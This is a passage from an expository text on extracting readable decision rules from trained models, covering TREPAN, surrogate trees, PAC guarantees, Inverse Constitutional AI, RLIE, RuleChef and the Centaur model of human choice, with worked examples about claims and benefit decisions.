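2. **Choose a node to expand.** TREPAN estimates what share of cases reach each unfinished node and how often the tree already agrees with the network there. It expands the node with the highest value of reach × (1 − fidelity). A node that 40% of cases reach, with 90% fidelity, scores 0.04. One that only 10% reach, with 50% fidelity, scores 0.05 and comes first.
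3. **Generate extra cases.** An ordinary program runs short of examples in the lower branches, because each question divides them again. TREPAN tops up the node until it has at least 1,000 cases (in Craven and Shavlik's experiments). It draws a value for each feature from the range and frequencies in the training data, keeps only combinations that would reach this node, and has the network decide them.
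4. **Pick a question.** TREPAN finds the yes-or-no question that best separates the network's approvals from its refusals. It then tries to build this into an m-of-n question, which asks whether at least m of n listed conditions hold, by adding one condition at a time.
5. **Stop.** A node becomes a leaf once TREPAN is 95% confident that at least 95% of the cases reaching it get the same decision. The whole tree stops growing at a limit that the user sets, here 15 questions.

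Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four public datasets: one on heart disease, one on votes in the US Congress and two on DNA. The table compares TREPAN's trees with the networks and with trees that C4.5, a standard program, fitted directly to the data. The last two columns give the average number of questions per tree.

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | C4.5 questions | TREPAN questions |
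|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 | 10.0 |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 | 11.2 |

TREPAN's trees were less accurate than the networks but more accurate than C4.5's on all four tasks, though the difference on promoters could have been due to chance. Counting questions slightly understates the complexity of TREPAN's trees, because an m-of-n question contains several conditions. Its protein-coding trees listed 36 conditions on average, still far fewer than C4.5's 155.

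TREPAN draws each feature separately, so its invented cases can combine values that never occur together, such as a minor scratch and a £9,000 repair bill. It may therefore use queries on network behaviour that no real claim will ever trigger. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, address this by fitting a statistical model with several clusters to all the features together, then drawing new cases from it. They prove that with enough queries their tree converges on the one the same procedure would build if it had the network's answer to every possible case. The proof doesn't show that a small tree will describe the network well.

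### A tree that is true to the network and false to the benefit

Suppose that a network trained on the welfare benefit applies four of the six conditions perfectly and makes no use of age or distance. The networks that Steging and colleagues trained on ordinary cases came close to this. TREPAN might start by asking whether the applicant paid the most recent contribution, then build this up into the question of whether the applicant paid at least four of the last five. The network refuses everyone who didn't, so that branch ends in a leaf. On the other branch TREPAN generates applicants who all have enough contributions and looks for what separates the ones the network approves. The finished tree could be as short as this:

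1. Did the applicant pay at least four of the last five contributions? If not, refuse.
2. Is the applicant the patient's spouse, not absent from the UK, and in possession of no more than £3,000? If all three hold, pay. Otherwise refuse.

Before it accepts the "pay" leaf, TREPAN generates applicants who meet both conditions but vary in everything else, including age and distance, and the network approves all of them. If the network refused 5% or more of such applicants, the chance of 59 approvals in a row would be below 5%, so a few dozen queries are enough to justify the leaf.

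This tree matches the network's answers in 100% of cases. Its accuracy on ordinary cases is 98.95%, which is the share that the four conditions alone decide correctly. On the test set that isolates age and gender, it classifies everyone as eligible and is right about half the time. For example, both the network and the tree would grant the benefit to a woman of 30 with £500 in the bank, whose husband is an in-patient 200 miles away, if she met the remaining conditions. Under the actual rule she is ineligible, both because she is too young and because her husband's hospital is too far away for an in-patient.

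TREPAN's tree describes the network correctly. Anyone who knows the benefit will quickly notice that the tree never mentions age, which the network's 99% accuracy had concealed, and can ask for more training cases in which age decides the outcome. But an office that had lost its manual and adopted the tree as its rule would pay people of any age. The tree's fidelity to the network is the same in both cases, so the omission is found only if someone compares the tree with a source other than the model.

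The tree itself can also omit conditions that the network learned. TREPAN's stopping rule allows up to 5% exceptions at a leaf, so a condition that rarely changes a decision may never appear. Imputability in Dutch tort law, from the previous section, is that kind of condition. An analyst who finds a condition missing from a tree should test the model on a few cases that isolate it before concluding that the model lacks it.

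### Students that learn from scores

Most models can return a score, such as a 70% probability of refusal, as well as a decision. Training a second model to reproduce these scores is called distillation, and the original model is called the teacher and the second model the student. Scores contain more information than decisions because they distinguish a borderline refusal from an obvious one.

Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, measured the benefit of learning from a network's scores on a public collection of handwritten digits. Each node in their soft tree computes a weighted sum of all the inputs and turns it into a probability of sending the case right rather than left. The tree was 94.45% accurate when it learned from the true labels and 96.76% when it learned from the network's scores, while the network itself reached 99.21%. But a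 tree is only as readable as its individual questions, and each question in a soft tree weighs every pixel at once. A person can get an impression of what a node responds to from a picture of its weights, but a caseworker couldn't apply the equivalent question to a claim.

In *Distill-and-Compare* (2018), Tan, Caruana and colleagues audited models they couldn't inspect. They fitted one transparent student to a model's scores and a second student of the same type to what later happened to the same people. Each student adds up a separate curve for each feature, plus some terms for pairs of features, so an auditor can compare the two students' curves for a feature such as age. If the model's scores fall steeply with age and the outcomes don't, the model gives age too much weight. The researchers applied this method to several datasets, including loans and COMPAS, a commercial score that American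 courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. They also devised a statistical test for whether the auditor's data lack a feature that the audited model used.

An institution could extend the comparison to three student models, one fitted to the fine-tuned model's scores, one to the staff's recorded decisions and one to the eventual outcomes. At the invented insurer, an outcome might be whether a paid claim later proved fraudulent. If the curves for the model and the staff differed, the model would have imitated the staff incorrectly. If those curves matched each other but not the curve for outcomes, the model would have learned the staff's actual practice correctly, and the practice would be at fault. The student fitted to outcomes has the weakest data, because an insurer seldom learns whether a claim it refused was honest.

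The same distinction matters for credit scoring, one of the few areas where researchers have extracted rules using an institution's own records. In *Using Neural Network Rule Extraction and Decision Tables for Credit-Risk Evaluation*, Baesens, Setiono and colleagues (2003) used a public German dataset and the records of lenders in the Benelux countries. They trained networks to separate good payers from bad ones and ran three extraction programs on them. Two of these, TREPAN and a decompositional method called Neurorule, produced short rules that compared well in accuracy with C4.5 and a standard statistical formula. One rule for a lender marked applicants as bad risks if they wanted cash for more than a year, had almost no savings and had been customers for three years or less. The researchers then arranged the rules in decision tables, which list every combination of conditions, so that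 a reader could look up an applicant and check for gaps and contradictions.

These rules describe which borrowers repaid. Learning how loan officers chose whom to lend to would require training on the officers' decisions. The study is good evidence that extraction works on a lender's real data, but it doesn't show whether the method can recover a lender's unwritten criteria.

### The length of an exact rule

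TREPAN's trees are approximations. For some networks, *NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) showed that a decompositional method can extract rules that agree with the network on every possible input. Many networks use units that output zero until their weighted input passes a threshold, after which the output rises in a straight line. If every input to such a network is a choice from a short list, such as red or yellow, the possible cases fall into groups within which each unit follows a simple linear formula. NN2Rules finds these groups for the first layer, combines them layer by layer, and produces a list of the conditions under which the network answers yes.

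Lal and Mithal's toy example is a network that uses a tomato's colour and size to decide whether it is ripe. One unit is active only if the tomato is red and not small. After combining the units, the method returns two rules, which classify a tomato as ripe if it is red and big or if it is red and medium. All other tomatoes count as unripe.

Real datasets give much longer lists. The researchers trained networks with nine hidden units on four public datasets and extracted every rule that gave a yes. They also made a shorter version with only the rules that applied to at least one training case.

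| Dataset | Exact rules | Rules kept | Fidelity of the kept rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% |
| Contraception | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% |
| Nursery admissions | 280 | 242 | 98.5% |
| Car ratings | 182 | 163 | 94.5% |

The income data contain 1,793 distinct training cases with a positive answer, so a list of those cases would be one-seventh as long as the list of exact rules. The exact list is long partly because the method considers features in a fixed order, which splits some rules into several narrower ones. Even the shortened list of 553 rules is more than anyone could keep in mind, and it describes a network with nine hidden units, which is tiny compared with any language model.

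Lal and Mithal also measured fidelity separately on the test cases that the network got wrong. Their comparison method was a simplified TREPAN, which fitted a tree to the network's decisions on the training cases without generating new cases. On the car ratings, its fidelity was 95.1% overall but 38.5% on the network's errors. Judging from the percentages, the network probably made only about 13 test errors, so the exact figure means little, but fidelity was lower on the errors than overall for all four datasets. This is a problem for an institution because a manager is most likely to consult the extracted rule when a decision looks wrong, and the rule is least likely to match the model in those cases.

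Shortening a rule list can also change what it describes. In *From MLPs to Logic* (2026), Alsowail, Ho and Mackie extracted 14 rules from a network that classifies breast tumours in a public dataset. The rules were 89% accurate, against 94% for the network, and removing three of them raised accuracy to 92%. Pruning for accuracy brings the rules closer to the recorded answers, but may take them further from what the network does. An analyst who wants to describe the model should instead prune by fidelity, which measures how often the rules agree with the model's answers.

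### Trees with a guarantee

A fidelity score comes from a sample, and the tree might do worse on other cases. Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues, in *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2025), calculate how many queries are enough to limit this risk. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct": with high probability, the tree disagrees with the model on only a small share of cases. Their formula for the number of queries m is

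m ≥ ln(|H|·(k + 1) / (δ·εᵏ)) / ε + k

Here ε is the disagreement rate the analyst will accept, δ is the acceptable risk that the guarantee fails, |H| is the number of candidate trees, and k is the number of queried cases on which the chosen tree may disagree with the model.

The reasoning is simplest when k = 0, where the tree must match the model on every queried case. A tree is bad if it disagrees with the model on more than a share ε of all cases. A bad tree matches the model on one random case with probability below 1 − ε, and on m random cases with probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad trees, so the probability that any of them matches the model on all m queries is at most |H|·e^(−εm). This bound is at most δ when m ≥ ln(|H|/δ)/ε, which is the formula with k = 0. The number of queries needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible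 trees, but it doubles when ε is halved.

Ozaki and colleagues applied this to four language models of the BERT family, which fill in missing words. They used sentences such as "___ was born after 1970 in Africa and is a singer", following a 2023 study by Blum and colleagues, and recorded whether each model rated "she" or "he" as more likely. The sentences varied across five birth periods, nine places and eight occupations. With these 22 features, ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.1, a tree with three questions requires 132 queries. A tree with 18 questions requires 329, or 479 if its answers may differ from the model's on 15 of the queries. Occupation mattered most in the resulting trees, and the most frequent rule was that a nurse is "she".

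The guarantee is weak because, with ε = 0.2, the tree may still disagree with the model in up to a fifth of cases. The researchers could also have asked the model about all 360 possible sentences with fewer queries than their largest sample used. Neither problem is inherent to the method. By the same formula, limiting disagreement to 1% for a tree with 18 questions, with a 5% risk of failure, would take about 6,700 queries, which a language model can answer in an afternoon.

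A more serious limitation is that the proof assumes some tree in the set matches the model perfectly. A tree short enough to read is very unlikely to match a language model trained on casework that closely. The analyst can avoid the assumption by testing the finished tree on fresh random cases, which gives an unbiased estimate of its fidelity for any model. All such figures apply only to cases like the ones she sampled.

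### Rudin's objection

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that institutions making serious decisions shouldn't use surrogates this way. If a surrogate agreed with the model on everything, the institution could use the surrogate and wouldn't need the model. But a surrogate that agrees on 90% of cases gives a false account of the other 10%, and the reader doesn't know which cases those are. Rudin concludes that the institution should train a readable model from the start. In her experience, readable models lose little or no accuracy when the data consist of meaningful, well-organised features.

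Rudin's main example is COMPAS. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a formula to its scores, found that race had a significant weight, and took this as evidence that the score was biased. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on age along a curve that the formula couldn't represent. Race is correlated with age and criminal history in those data, so it could have gained weight in the formula by compensating for the missing curve, even if COMPAS didn't use race. Although the formula predicted the scores fairly well (fidelity), it may not have reflected how COMPAS produced them (faithfulness).

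One reply is that an opaque model may be worth building just to supply labels for a tree, even if the institution never uses it to make decisions. Craven and Shavlik's trees, fitted to a network's answers, were more accurate than trees fitted directly to the data. Iqbal doubts that training the network is worth the trouble, because it is imperfect and the analyst has to train a tree either way. Lal and Mithal's simplified TREPAN is a partial test, because it was trained on the same cases as an ordinary tree and differed only in using the network's answers as labels. Relabelling raised accuracy from 61.0% to 65.1% on contraception data and from 93.4% to 96.0% on car data, but by only 0.2 points on income data and not at all on nursery admissions. A network can smooth out noise in the record, as Goldberg's formulas smoothed out a clinician's day-to-day inconsistency. The comparison somewhat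 favours relabelling, however, because ordinary tree programs choose one question at a time without looking ahead. Rudin and her colleagues have built programs that search directly for the best short rule list.

Another reply is that an incomplete description can still help find faults. The two-question tree for the welfare benefit would have exposed the missing age condition even at 90% fidelity. Rudin's argument is much stronger against using a surrogate to tell a particular applicant why she was refused, because the surrogate may be wrong about her.

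An institution whose cases are already in a table of meaningful facts should probably follow Rudin's advice to fit one readable model directly to its past decisions and another to the opaque model's answers, then adopt the better one if it loses little accuracy. Her evidence does not cover free text, where there is no readable model to start from.

### What a tree needs from a case file

Every success in this section began with a list of features that someone else had chosen. Goldberg's clinicians received 11 scores, the Benelux lenders had application forms, and Ozaki and colleagues took their 22 features from Blum and colleagues. A claim that consists of a letter, two emails and a garage's invoice has no such list. A language model can read those documents directly, but somebody has to choose the features before a tree can be fitted.

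Words and phrases can serve as features, since a program can record whether each one appears. Watson and colleagues used 5,000 such features in a classifier trained on employment tribunal cases. But a tree built from phrases will split on whether the file contains "unfortunately", which isn't a usable criterion for a caseworker, and it will miss a late claim if the author never uses the word "late".

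The alternative is to have people or another model record chosen facts about each file, such as whether it contains a garage's report. The choice of facts limits how closely any tree can match the model. In the insurer's 100 test claims, the extracted rule agreed with the model 95 times. No tree that uses only the report and the deadline could do better, even with more queries or more branches, because the rule already gives the model's majority answer for each combination of the two. The other five decisions depend on something else in the files.

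The way a fact is recorded can change whether a fitted formula is more accurate than the person it imitates. Dawes describes a study by Libby in which 43 loan officers used five financial ratios to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers predicted correctly for 74% of the firms, and formulas fitted to their judgements did so for 72%. Such formulas rarely do worse than the people they imitate. Goldberg then rescaled the ratios, some of which had a few extreme values, and fitted the formulas again. This time 72% of the formulas were more accurate than the officers they imitated.

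TREPAN's extra cases are also harder to create for letters than for tables. A program can change an applicant's age in a table and leave everything else alone, but rewriting a letter so that the claim is late will also alter its tone, length and detail, and the model may respond to any of these. Wang and colleagues' models, for example, apparently learned a peculiarity of the rewriting from rewritten court cases.

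Dawes thought that experts were good at knowing what to look for but poor at combining what they found. He cites a study by the psychologist Hillel Einhorn of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, in which doctors recorded features of each patient's biopsy and then rated the overall severity of the disease. A formula that combined the recorded features predicted how long the patients lived, but the doctors' overall ratings did not. Fitting a tree automates the combining, but somebody must already have identified and recorded the features. For free-text casework, the hard part of extracting a rule is therefore finding and naming the features, which calls for a method that can work in ordinary language.

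## Rules written in ordinary language

A language model can read a whole claim file and suggest a criterion such as "refuse when the damage predates the policy", so nobody has to list features first. The analyst gives a model other than the fine-tuned one a batch of cases with their decisions and asks what criteria would explain them. She then has a model apply those criteria to other cases and counts how often the results match the decisions already made on them. The count measures fidelity if the fine-tuned model made those decisions, and accuracy if the staff did.

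*It's 2025* (Baker, 2025) describes a simple version. One model, the overseer, writes instructions, and a cheaper model, the underling, applies them to each case. After every round, the overseer receives the underling's score and a few of its right and wrong answers, then rewrites the instructions. The process stops when three rounds bring no improvement. Baker disguised some public datasets so that the models couldn't rely on their training data, for example by presenting Titanic passengers as medical patients. Translated back, one set of instructions predicts death for anyone with four or more siblings or spouses aboard, for males over three who boarded at Southampton, and for females who boarded at Queenstown on very cheap tickets. It predicts survival for everyone else.

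Baker reports that groups of three such instruction sets, combined by vote, beat established readable methods on five of six datasets. The scores need checking, because his baseline that always gives the most common answer is less than 50% accurate on five of the six. That should rarely happen when there are only two possible answers.

### Inverse Constitutional AI

Constitutional AI is a way of training a chatbot on feedback from a model that follows a written list of principles, the constitution. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, reversed this by starting from the feedback and looking for the principles. Their data are pairs of chatbot answers, each with a record of which answer someone preferred. They wanted the list of at most n principles that lets a model best reproduce those choices:

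maximise agreement(pₒ, p_M(c)) over all lists c with |c| ≤ n

Here pₒ stands for the original choices and p_M(c) for the choices that a language model M makes with the list c in its prompt. Agreement is the percentage of choices that match. Nobody can try every possible list, so the method searches in five steps:

1. **Propose.** A language model sees one pair and the recorded choice, and suggests principles that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output". It does this for many pairs.
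2. **Cluster.** Another program converts each principle into a series of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups principles with similar numbers.
3. **Remove duplicates.** The program keeps one principle from each group, chosen at random.
4. **Test.** A language model applies each remaining principle to every pair and votes for the first answer, the second answer or "not relevant".
5. **Filter.** The program drops principles that are wrong more often than right, or relevant to less than 10% of pairs. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect votes and keeps the top n.

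For casework, the analyst would replace each pair with a case and its decision. She would also have to lower the 10% threshold. If only 3% of claims involve damage older than the policy, the default setting discards a good rule about such damage.

Findeis and colleagues ran their experiments on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, which are now several generations old. They first used datasets of 30 pairs, each dataset built to follow three principles, such as preferring cats to dogs. The extracted lists often closely matched these principles. They then used AlpacaEval, a public collection of people's preferences between chatbot answers, and extracted lists from 65 pairs at a time. GPT-4o already shared most of these preferences, so it reproduced the choices about equally well with or without a list, and a high score on such data is little evidence of the list's quality.

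Reversing all the recorded choices made a harder test. GPT-4o matched 27% of the reversed choices without a list of rules and 66% with one. On a larger sample, the figures were 34% and 61%. This shows that a list can override a model's defaults, but taking the opposite of GPT-4o's answers without a list would have matched about 73% of the reversed choices in the first sample and 66% in the larger one. GPT-3.5 Turbo did no better than chance with the lists that had worked for GPT-4o, so the result depended on which model used them.

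### How principles combine

Suppose that the analyst at the invented insurer obtains two principles:

- Refuse when the damage predates the policy.
- Pay when the insurer's agent promised in writing to cover the damage.

The first principle applies to 40 of her claims, and staff decided 36 of them accordingly. The second applies to 20, and staff decided 18 accordingly, so each principle is 90% accurate. Six claims fall under both because an agent promised to cover damage that was older than the policy. Staff paid four of these and refused two, which accounts for every exception to either principle.

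A new clerk can't tell from the two principles what to do with such a claim. Inverse Constitutional AI would list the refusal principle first, because it has 36 − 4 = 32 net correct votes and the promise principle has 18 − 2 = 16. A clerk who treated that order as a ranking would refuse all six claims and contradict the staff on four, while paying all six because of the promise would contradict them on two. Giving each principle one vote produces a tie, and a language model would then decide from what it had already learned about promises. The analyst can repair the refusal principle by adding "unless an agent promised cover in writing", but she has to read the six claims to see that it needs repair, because the two 90% scores don't show it.

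*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) measures how much this matters. It separates three jobs: a discoverer proposes principles, an annotator decides which way each principle points in each case, and an executor turns these votes into a decision. In Inverse Constitutional AI, the executor is a language model that receives the whole list of principles and gives an answer, so nobody can see how it settled conflicts between them.

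The researchers compared that opaque executor with four transparent ones, using six language models and three public collections of preferences between chatbot answers. Majority vote counts the principles on each side. Priority vote follows the applicable principle that was most accurate in training. The other two are a decision tree and a set of many small trees, both fitted to the votes. The table gives averages, in percent, over the 18 combinations of dataset and model. "Refined" refers to ICAI+, the researchers' improved way of finding principles.

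| Executor | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, refined | Agreement with language model, original | Agreement with language model, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 64.5 | 65.5 | – | – |
| Majority vote | 60.7 | 64.6 | 73.4 | 78.4 |
| Priority vote | 60.1 | 62.5 | 71.0 | 75.2 |
| Many small trees | 61.3 | 64.6 | 72.8 | 76.5 |
| Decision tree | 58.0 | 62.3 | 67.3 | 74.8 |

Given the same principles, the language model and the majority vote gave the same answer only 73.4% of the time, where coin tosses would have agreed 50% of the time. A decision rule therefore includes both the principles and the method used to apply them, and an institution that reports only one has left out part of its rule. Any measured accuracy applies to that combination of principles and method.

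Some of the disagreement comes from how models interpret each principle rather than how they combine them. When two models both considered a principle relevant to a pair of answers, they agreed on which answer it favoured 72.2% of the time. When a single model applied the same principle twice, it picked the same answer both times in 80.5% of cases. Much of the disagreement between models is therefore noise that a single model also produces, and the remaining eight points or so reflect different understandings of the same words.

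ICAI+ tests each proposed principle on a sample of up to 100 comparisons. It discards principles that rarely apply or are little better than chance, and has the discoverer rewrite mediocre ones after seeing some of their successes and failures. This refinement raised the majority vote's accuracy by about four points and the language model's by only one, which nearly closed the gap between them. Clifford and colleagues infer that the language model had been compensating for vague principles with its own preferences. Agreement between models on what a principle favours rose only slightly, to 73.0%.

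They also proved a result about decision trees, which the previous section discussed. A tree that exactly reproduces a majority vote among d principles, where d is odd, needs at least 2^((d−1)/2) leaves. For 29 principles that is 16,384 leaves, while a tree that follows a fixed ranking of them needs only 59. An analyst who fits a short tree to a model that weighs many considerations will therefore tend to get something that looks like a ranking, whether or not the model uses one.

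All this evidence is about people's preferences among chatbot answers, where even the best executor was right only about two-thirds of the time. Claims decisions may be more regular, and an analyst can easily run the same comparison on her own rules. The claims on which the executors disagree are the ones to show the claims staff.

### Weights and programs

One way to settle how rules combine is to fit a weight to each. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RLIE*, have a language model propose rules from a sample of cases, then judge every training case under every rule. The judgement z is +1 if the rule points to yes, −1 if it points to no and 0 if it doesn't apply. A standard statistical method, logistic regression, then finds the weights β and the constant b that best reproduce the recorded answers:

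probability of yes = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = b + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + …

If the refusal principle had a weight of 1.2, the promise principle a weight of 1.9 and b were zero, a claim to which both principles applied would score −1.2 + 1.9 = 0.7, which gives a 67% probability of payment. The fitting also pushes the weights of unhelpful rules to zero. RLIE then shows the language model the 20 cases that the formula got most wrong, prompts it for new or revised rules, and fits the weights again. RLIE keeps at most ten rules.

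Yang and colleagues tested this on six public tasks, such as spotting fake reviews and predicting which of two tweets people would share more. With DeepSeek-V3.2 writing the rules, the fitted formula was right 73.5% of the time on average. When the language model decided from the rules itself, the average fell to 70.8%. Adding the formula's weights to the prompt lowered it further, to 68.6%. Even when the prompt also contained the formula's answer, the average was 71.7%. The language model was useful for writing rules and judging whether each one applied, but it was worse than the formula at combining those judgments into a decision.

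The weights make the rules harder for people to apply. A caseworker can follow "refuse unless an agent promised cover", but she needs a calculator for ten weighted rules. The formula also gives each rule the same weight in every case, so two facts that interact, like distance and type of patient in the welfare benefit, have to appear in a single rule, which a language model can write.

Another solution is to have an ordinary program execute the rules. In *RuleChef* (Kovács, Verdha and Recski, 2026), a language model writes the rules as code and revises them after failures, but only the code runs on new cases. RuleChef keeps a revision only if the rules still work on examples that the language model hasn't seen. The code always gives the same answer for the same case, and a person can edit it.

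Kovács and colleagues tested rules written as character patterns, such as four to six digits followed by a slash and two to four more digits. On decisions of the European Court of Human Rights, these patterns found dates, quantities and case numbers better than a prompted language model did, but they were worse at finding names, organisations and other items that depend on meaning. A condition such as "the damage predates the policy" also depends on meaning, so it would be hard to capture in a pattern.

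Their experiment with feedback is more encouraging for casework. One pattern meant to find quantities also matched case numbers such as 1432/03. The researchers wrote one sentence telling the system never to do this, and one sentence about each of two other rules. The repair took 92 seconds and raised the F1 score for quantities from 5.7 to 35.6. The other two rules improved by 3.4 and 0.6 points. An unrelated category lost 2.7 points, about as much as scores vary between runs.

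RuleChef can also learn rules from another model's answers. In one test, a language model sorted bank customers' questions by topic. From 50 of its answers, RuleChef wrote 40 rules, which covered about half of new questions and were right on 96% of those. The rest could still go to the original model. That model was prompted, not fine-tuned, but RuleChef uses only a model's inputs and outputs, so an institution could also apply it to a fine-tuned model.

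### Extracting from the model or from the record

All these methods also work on recorded decisions, so an institution needs a reason to use a fine-tuned model instead. One reason is that it may not have access to the records. Privacy rules can require it to delete or lock away old files, and a partner organisation may share a model but not its clients' letters.

The analyst can also use the model to test cases that the record doesn't contain. If no past claim combined a thin file with a garage's report, she can write one and see what the model outputs. She learns only how the model treats such a claim, and that output may be wrong.

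A third reason is that some past decisions are inconsistent with the rest. Inverse Constitutional AI proposes principles one decision at a time, so if a clerk refused a claim because he misread it, the language model will generate a principle that justifies the mistake. Filtering removes many of these principles, but fewer arise if the fine-tuned model first replaces unusual decisions with typical ones. Lal and Mithal's relabelling experiment suggests that the gain is small at best.

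However, the model adds errors. If a rule matches the model on 95% of cases and the model matches the staff on 90%, the rule may match the staff on as few as 85%. The model's general knowledge may help it interpret the record, but all its information about this particular institution came from the record, and training may not have preserved all of it. Someone searching the welfare-benefit record could still find the few cases that depended on age or distance, but could not detect them by examining a network that ignored them.

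In RuleChef's bank experiment, rules learned from correct labels covered 62.5% of questions and were right on 97.6% of those. Both figures were slightly higher than for rules learned by observation. But the labelled run produced 126 rules and the observed run 40, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of learning from labels.

An institution that still has its files can write and test its rule using those files, and also use the fine-tuned model to find what the rule misses. Psychologists have tried this with a much larger model of human decisions.

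### Centaur

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta, on more than 10 million choices that about 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. They wrote out each participant's session as text and trained the model, which they called Centaur, to predict the choices. They trained only an adapter, which has 0.15% as many weights as the base model.

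When tested on participants it hadn't seen, Centaur gave the choice a person made an average probability of about 64%, compared with 56% for the base model and 57% for the specialised theories psychologists had built for particular experiments. (These are geometric averages, calculated from the published log-likelihoods.) Centaur beat the specialised theories in all but one experiment.

The researchers then used Centaur to improve a readable theory of how people choose between two products. Participants saw whether each of four experts had rated each product positively, and they knew that some experts were more reliable than others. The original study of this experiment had considered three strategies: weighting experts by reliability, counting them equally, or following the most reliable expert who distinguished between the products. Binz and colleagues proceeded as follows:

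1. **Write a rule from the record.** They gave participants' choices to DeepSeek-R1, a language model that reasons in writing, and asked for explanations. One was that people choose the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties.
2. **Turn it into a formula and score it.** They used the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which measures how badly a formula fits and adds a penalty for each adjustable number. Lower is better. The new rule beat all three original strategies with a score of 181.7, but Centaur scored 72.5, so people's choices contained a pattern that the rule had missed.
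3. **Find the largest gaps.** They looked at the ten choices on which Centaur's prediction was most superior to the rule's. In all of them, the person had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings but the approval of a more reliable expert.
4. **Revise the rule.** They replaced the strict tie-break with a weighted average of the two strategies, which scored 71.7.

In the revised formula, an expert's positive rating adds σ·t + (1 − σ) to a product's score. t is 1 for the most reliable expert, then 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 for the others, and σ is a number between 0 and 1 fitted to each person. If only the most reliable expert likes product A and only the two least reliable experts like product B, A scores 1 and B scores 2 − 1.625σ, so A scores higher for anyone whose σ is above about 0.62. Under DeepSeek-R1's rule, B would always be the more likely choice.

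The choices that Centaur predicts correctly but the rule gets wrong are more useful than an ordinary list of the rule's mistakes. Some mistakes are unavoidable because people are inconsistent, but if Centaur predicted the choice, it was predictable and the rule is missing something. Centaur's own errors have a limited effect because the researchers fitted and scored the final formula on people's choices, not on Centaur's predictions. However, they scored it on the same participants whose choices had suggested the revision, so a test on new participants would be stronger evidence.

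A person still had to notice what the ten choices had in common. In *Automated scientific minimization of regret*, Binz, Rmus and colleagues (2025) gave that job to a language model as well. On a task of the same type, the automated procedure found readable formulas that predicted people's choices about as well as is possible given how inconsistent those choices are.

An insurer could do the same with its fine-tuned model. The analyst would write a rule from the record, list the claims where the model predicted the staff's decision and the rule didn't, and read those with the largest gaps. She would need claims the model had not seen in training, since it may have memorized the others.

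### Objections to Centaur

Many psychologists object that predicting people's behaviour doesn't explain it. The New York Times (2025) quoted Olivia Guest of Radboud University, who called prediction "a red herring" because Centaur's makers had used no theory of the mind to build it. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argues that Centaur leads towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, gave other language models a description of one well-known psychological task without training them on it. Some predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur did. Predicting choices well is therefore weak evidence that a model works as people do.

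Binz partly accepted this objection, telling The New York Times that Centaur doesn't yet provide a theory "out of the box" and that he hopes it can serve as a benchmark for new ones. The procedure above uses it only as a benchmark. The objection also applies to the revised formula, because people may choose as if they averaged two strategies while doing something else, as Rorer's programmed judge did. This matters less to an insurer that wants a rule for deciding claims than to a psychologist who wants to understand the mind.

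Centaur may rely on shortcuts, which is a more serious problem for an insurer. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) tested Centaur on four tasks that it predicts especially well. It still beat the specialised theories on all four when they removed the participants' instructions, and again when they replaced the instructions with an order always to answer "J". With only the sequence of past answers, it still beat them on two. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't understand the tasks and uses statistical cues, such as a person's tendency to repeat or alternate answers. Centaur's developers had not responded to questions about these findings when Live Science published *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*

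The evidence is weaker than it sounds. Centaur did significantly worse in all three conditions than with the original text, so it was using the instructions to some extent. The instruction to answer "J" is also a strange test of a model meant to predict people, because the rest of the text showed participants giving other answers. Liu and Ding say their results don't invalidate the general approach. In the product experiment, the ten largest gaps shared a pattern in the experts' ratings, which simply repeating answers would not produce.

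A fine-tuned claims model could have the same weakness if its training text included each clerk's previous decisions. It might then predict a refusal because the clerk had just refused three claims, and the analyst would not find the reason in the fourth file. She can check whether the prediction changes when she removes the earlier decisions.

Centaur also has trouble when it must continue from its own answers instead of people's real past choices, although *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* reports that it behaved much like people in three experiments of this kind. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) found that Centaur sometimes failed to switch at all in a task where the better option changes partway through. The base model was worse at predicting individual choices but behaved more like the simulated learner that had generated the data. On a card-sorting task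 outside its training data, Centaur predicted people's choices less well than a specialised theory and made many more errors than people do. An analyst who asks a fine-tuned model about invented claims is likewise relying on its answers without real decisions on those claims.

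## Concepts inside the model and rules built from them

Most of the methods covered so far use only the model's answers. An analyst who has the weights can also record the model's activations and search them for the concepts behind its decisions. The activations may already contain usable features of a free-text file, and they may show whether a rule that matches the answers also gives the right cause. Most of the evidence on methods that use activations comes from public benchmarks, and the closest example to casework is a model that grades eye scans.

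### Probes

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token. A single number in the list seldom stands for anything a person would recognise, but a pattern across many of them may. A probe looks for such a pattern. To build one for lateness, the analyst would take these steps:

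1. Label several hundred claims as late or on time.
2. Run the model on each claim and save its activations h at one layer.
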